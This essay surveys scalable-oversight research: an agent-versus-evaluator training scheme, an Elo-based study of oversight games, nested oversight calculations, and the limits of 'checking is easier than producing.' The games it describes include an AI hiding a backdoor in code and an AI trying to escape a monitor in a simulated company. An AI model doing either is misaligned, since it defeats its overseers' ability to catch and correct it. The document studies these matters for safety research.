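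One objection is that training could lead to many different evaluators that all fit the same starting examples. Suppose that all the good examples are proofs that are both correct and short. An evaluator that rewards correct proofs fits them, and so does one that rewards only correct proofs of less than a page. If the agent's bad examples are all incorrect proofs, they don't help to distinguish the two. The competition may make either evaluator very hard to fool, even if it isn't the one people wanted.

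Another commenter worried that the evaluator would learn something easy to measure, such as what makes people press a "Like" button, because it never interacts with people to find out what they want. A third asked whether the scheme only turns the problem of aligning one system into that of aligning a two-part system.

The author replied that the scheme splits the problem in two. Aligning the agent with the evaluator is the easier part, because the evaluator is a program that can run as often as needed. The examples are supposed to align the evaluator with people. The author was not sure that pressure from the agent would make the evaluator learn human preferences accurately, and saw evidence on both sides in GANs, whose images come much closer to real ones but still contain visible errors. One possible improvement was to let the evaluator ask people for more good examples.

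A GAN's discriminator learns to label everything from the generator as fake, which is always correct. But if the evaluator learned to label everything from the agent as bad, its labels would become less accurate as the agent improved, and all of a perfect agent's outputs would be mislabelled. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's outputs independently, and the evaluator can follow human values only as well as those checks do.

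### Measuring the race with Elo ratings

The oversight league proposal contains no experiments. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how oversight changes with capability. In its experiments, language models played games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Every model played both roles, called Houdini and Guard, which correspond to an adversarial agent and its evaluator.

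Each model gets a separate Elo rating for each role. If the evaluator's rating is R_E and the agent's is R_A, the evaluator's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_A − R_E)/400))

With equal ratings, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 1/2. If the evaluator is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

| Evaluator's deficit | Chance that the evaluator wins |
|---|---|
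| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the game ratings to be flat among models too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general capability, and level off once models play as well as possible. They found this pattern in a simple counting game that has a known winning strategy.

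The four oversight games were more complicated. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer through discussion. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, the agent hides a flaw in a program, and the evaluator looks for it. The program passes the usual tests but fails on an input the agent has chosen. In Wargames, an AI system in a simulated company tries to escape from a monitor, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

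| Game | How ratings changed with general capability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improved, the evaluator's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improved, the debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The agent improved quickly, the evaluator hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The evaluator improved, the agent hardly at all | 9.4% |

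At that gap, the estimate for Debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. It is much higher than the estimates for the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The steep line therefore seems to reflect their programming skill more than skill at deception, and it should level off once nearly all their backdoors work.

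### What the slopes imply for spending

The slope of each line shows how many rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general capability. If the evaluator's slope is m_E and the agent's is m_A, and their general capability rises by g_E and g_A, the evaluator's advantage changes by

m_E · g_E − m_A · g_A

To keep the same advantage, the evaluator's general capability must therefore rise by (m_A / m_E) · g_A. In a made-up example where the agent gains 100 points, the evaluator needs 50 more points if its slope is 1 and the agent's is 0.5, but 400 more if its slope is 0.25 and the agent's is 1.

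In games like Debate, a developer who wants better oversight can use a more capable model as the judge. In games like Backdoor Code, this would be a poor use of money, because the evaluator's performance barely improves with general capability. It would make more sense to give the evaluator expert labels, tools or practice on known backdoors, which could improve its performance without making it more capable in general. If none of these helps enough, the remaining choices are to slow the agent's development or change the task.

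Engels and colleagues recommend choosing oversight methods in which the evaluator starts ahead of the agent and gains more from extra capability. Their model leaves out training costs, but an evaluator that gains little from extra capability may still be worth improving if it costs much less to train than the agent.

### Oversight in several steps

If the gap between the evaluator and the agent is too large, a developer might cross it in stages. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees one that is slightly more capable. Each model that is successfully overseen becomes trusted and oversees the next, so the whole chain succeeds only if every step does.

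When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal, the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

[ 1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400) ]^(−n)

where G is the gap in general capability between the first evaluator and the final agent, and D is the gap between their ratings in the game. More steps make each gap smaller but add chances to fail. In the following example, G is 1,000 and D is 400, so an agent with the same general capability as the evaluator would be 600 points behind it in the game.

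| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 57.9% |
| 20 | 96.0% | 43.8% |

The best chain has six steps and raises the chance of success from 9% to 62%. The best number of steps grows with the gap in general capability, G. When the game strongly favours the evaluator, this number approaches G · ln(10) / 400, which is about nine steps for a gap of 1,500 points.

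Nested oversight works only because the game favours the evaluator when both sides are equally capable. If equal capability gave neither side an advantage, a single step across 400 points would succeed 9.1% of the time, and splitting it into two steps would lower that to 5.8%. Each smaller step would still be more likely to fail than to succeed, so adding steps would reduce the overall chance of success. A developer therefore needs to give the evaluator some other advantage before nested oversight can help.

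The success rates for the four games assume the best number of steps. That number rises with the gap for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range, but a single step is best again at larger gaps because the agent's steeper line gives it the advantage. According to the online summary *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the chance of success is close to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The paper makes an exception for Debate, where the chance levels off at about 50% because of guessing.

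Engels and colleagues also calculate how long control would last if developers had to repeat the process regularly and a single failure were permanent. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of no failure in k attempts is (1 − p)^k. With a failure rate of 1%, this chance falls to one half after 69 attempts. Like the oversight league, the calculation assumes a point of no return, so it is too pessimistic wherever developers can detect and repair a failure.

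### What the Elo model leaves out

The most important omission is that Engels and colleagues gave the models instructions for each role but did not train them against each other. They acknowledge that fine-tuning the models to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they could not do this with many of the proprietary models they used.

An agent trained against one particular evaluator may become much better at exploiting it while its general capability hardly changes. If the two start with equal ratings and this training raises the agent's rating against this evaluator by 200 points, the evaluator's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. A graph of general capability would not predict that change. Extra training for the evaluator could produce an equally large change in the other direction. The slopes therefore describe roughly where the two sides start, and the division of training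 may matter more after that.

The estimates also go well beyond the data, because they assume that the straight lines continue. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points, so no pair had a gap of 400. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have different slopes.

Like the oversight league's single scale, a single rating for each role can't represent an evaluator that is weak against most agents but strong against one. And success in nested oversight should mean that the next model is trustworthy enough to oversee others, which is a much stronger condition than beating that model in one game of Mafia or detecting one backdoor.

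Two papers from 2026 refer to the framework but do not test these points. *Thinking Out Loud* uses the idea of a capability gap to motivate a study of deception in negotiations between language models, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites the framework among related approaches. A useful follow-up would measure both sides' ratings in one game before and after training them against each other, and compare the results for different splits of compute between them.

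### When checking is easier than producing

People who hope the evaluator's lead will last often rely on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. If this is true of a task, the evaluator can stay effective with less general ability than the agent.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains the claim by treating reasoning as the search for a path from the premises to a conclusion. Suppose the path has 20 steps, with three plausible options at each. The agent has about 3.5 billion possible paths to choose from, while the evaluator only has to check the 20 steps of the path it receives.

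This advantage does not exist for every task. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that the usual evidence comes from problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Saying that checking is easier for these problems is a much weaker claim than saying it is easier for all problems. One counterexample is that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

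One commenter replied that an evaluator can refuse work it cannot assess. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, an evaluator could reject any program that does not obviously stop.

The post's defenders answered that the real danger is work that looks obviously right but is wrong. Someone who wants to hide a security flaw in software needs only one good hiding place, while the reviewer has to examine all the code. The commenter agreed but replied that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once another system has pointed it out, which is also the hope behind debate.

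An evaluator can confirm a reported flaw with one check, but to approve a piece of work it must conclude that the work has no serious flaws. A critic makes it easier to confirm flaws, but it helps with approval only if it finds nearly all the flaws. Approval matters most when the agent is trained against the evaluator, because the agent tends to learn whichever flaws the evaluator and the critic both miss.

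### Proofs and open-ended judgement

A complete proof contains everything an evaluator needs to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. If a step is unclear, the evaluator can send the proof back. If two evaluators disagree about a step, they can write it out in more detail until one of them turns out to be wrong. A developer can therefore get reliable, though possibly expensive, labels for retraining an evaluator that has fallen behind.

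Checking proofs is still hard for language models. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes their grading as unstable and proposes an algorithm that chooses among several candidate grades, each with its own analysis of the errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap models agreed with the correct pass-or-fail grades as well as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) identifies where smaller models fall short and uses special prompts to help them.

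These results suggest that a good proof checker is practical even when the agent is large. But the models did not write the proofs to satisfy these particular checkers, so the results show only that the evaluator has a lead at the start of training, not that its lead lasts.

In open-ended work, much of what matters can't be checked by reading the output. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a new diet, which takes a few words to propose and years to test. Even an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. A research plan may convince every expert who reads it and still fail for a reason nobody could have known without trying it.

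*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging is easier than producing in creative work, perhaps by a wider margin than elsewhere. It is hard to come up with a story that is both good and different from existing stories, but a reader can judge a finished one quickly. The paper calls this argument informal and notes that the judgement is only approximate. Choosing stories by it improves them on average but does not guarantee that any particular story is good.

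That may be enough for choosing the best of a few drafts, but it is a weak basis for long training. If the evaluator begins to prefer a certain kind of ornate prose, experienced readers may disagree about whether this is a mistake, and no step-by-step check will settle it. The developer then has no clear labels for correcting the evaluator. Research plans present the same problem until somebody carries them out.

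A developer can sometimes make work easier to check by preparing in advance. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions answer keys for mathematics problems and thorough tests for programs. For a research plan, the developer could run a few small experiments and compare the results with what the plan predicted. This takes longer than asking a judge to assess the plan, but it gives the evaluator experimental results, which the agent's writing cannot change.

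Training may also close the gap between a model's ability to recognise good answers and its ability to produce them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a theory that the two abilities converge as a model repeatedly improves itself. It also cites cases in which models were already better at producing than at checking, and leaves open why the gap sometimes reverses. If the theory is right, an agent trained on the verdicts of a copy of itself will eventually be able to produce everything the copy can recognise as good. Further progress would then require information that neither has, such as new expert labels or experimental results.
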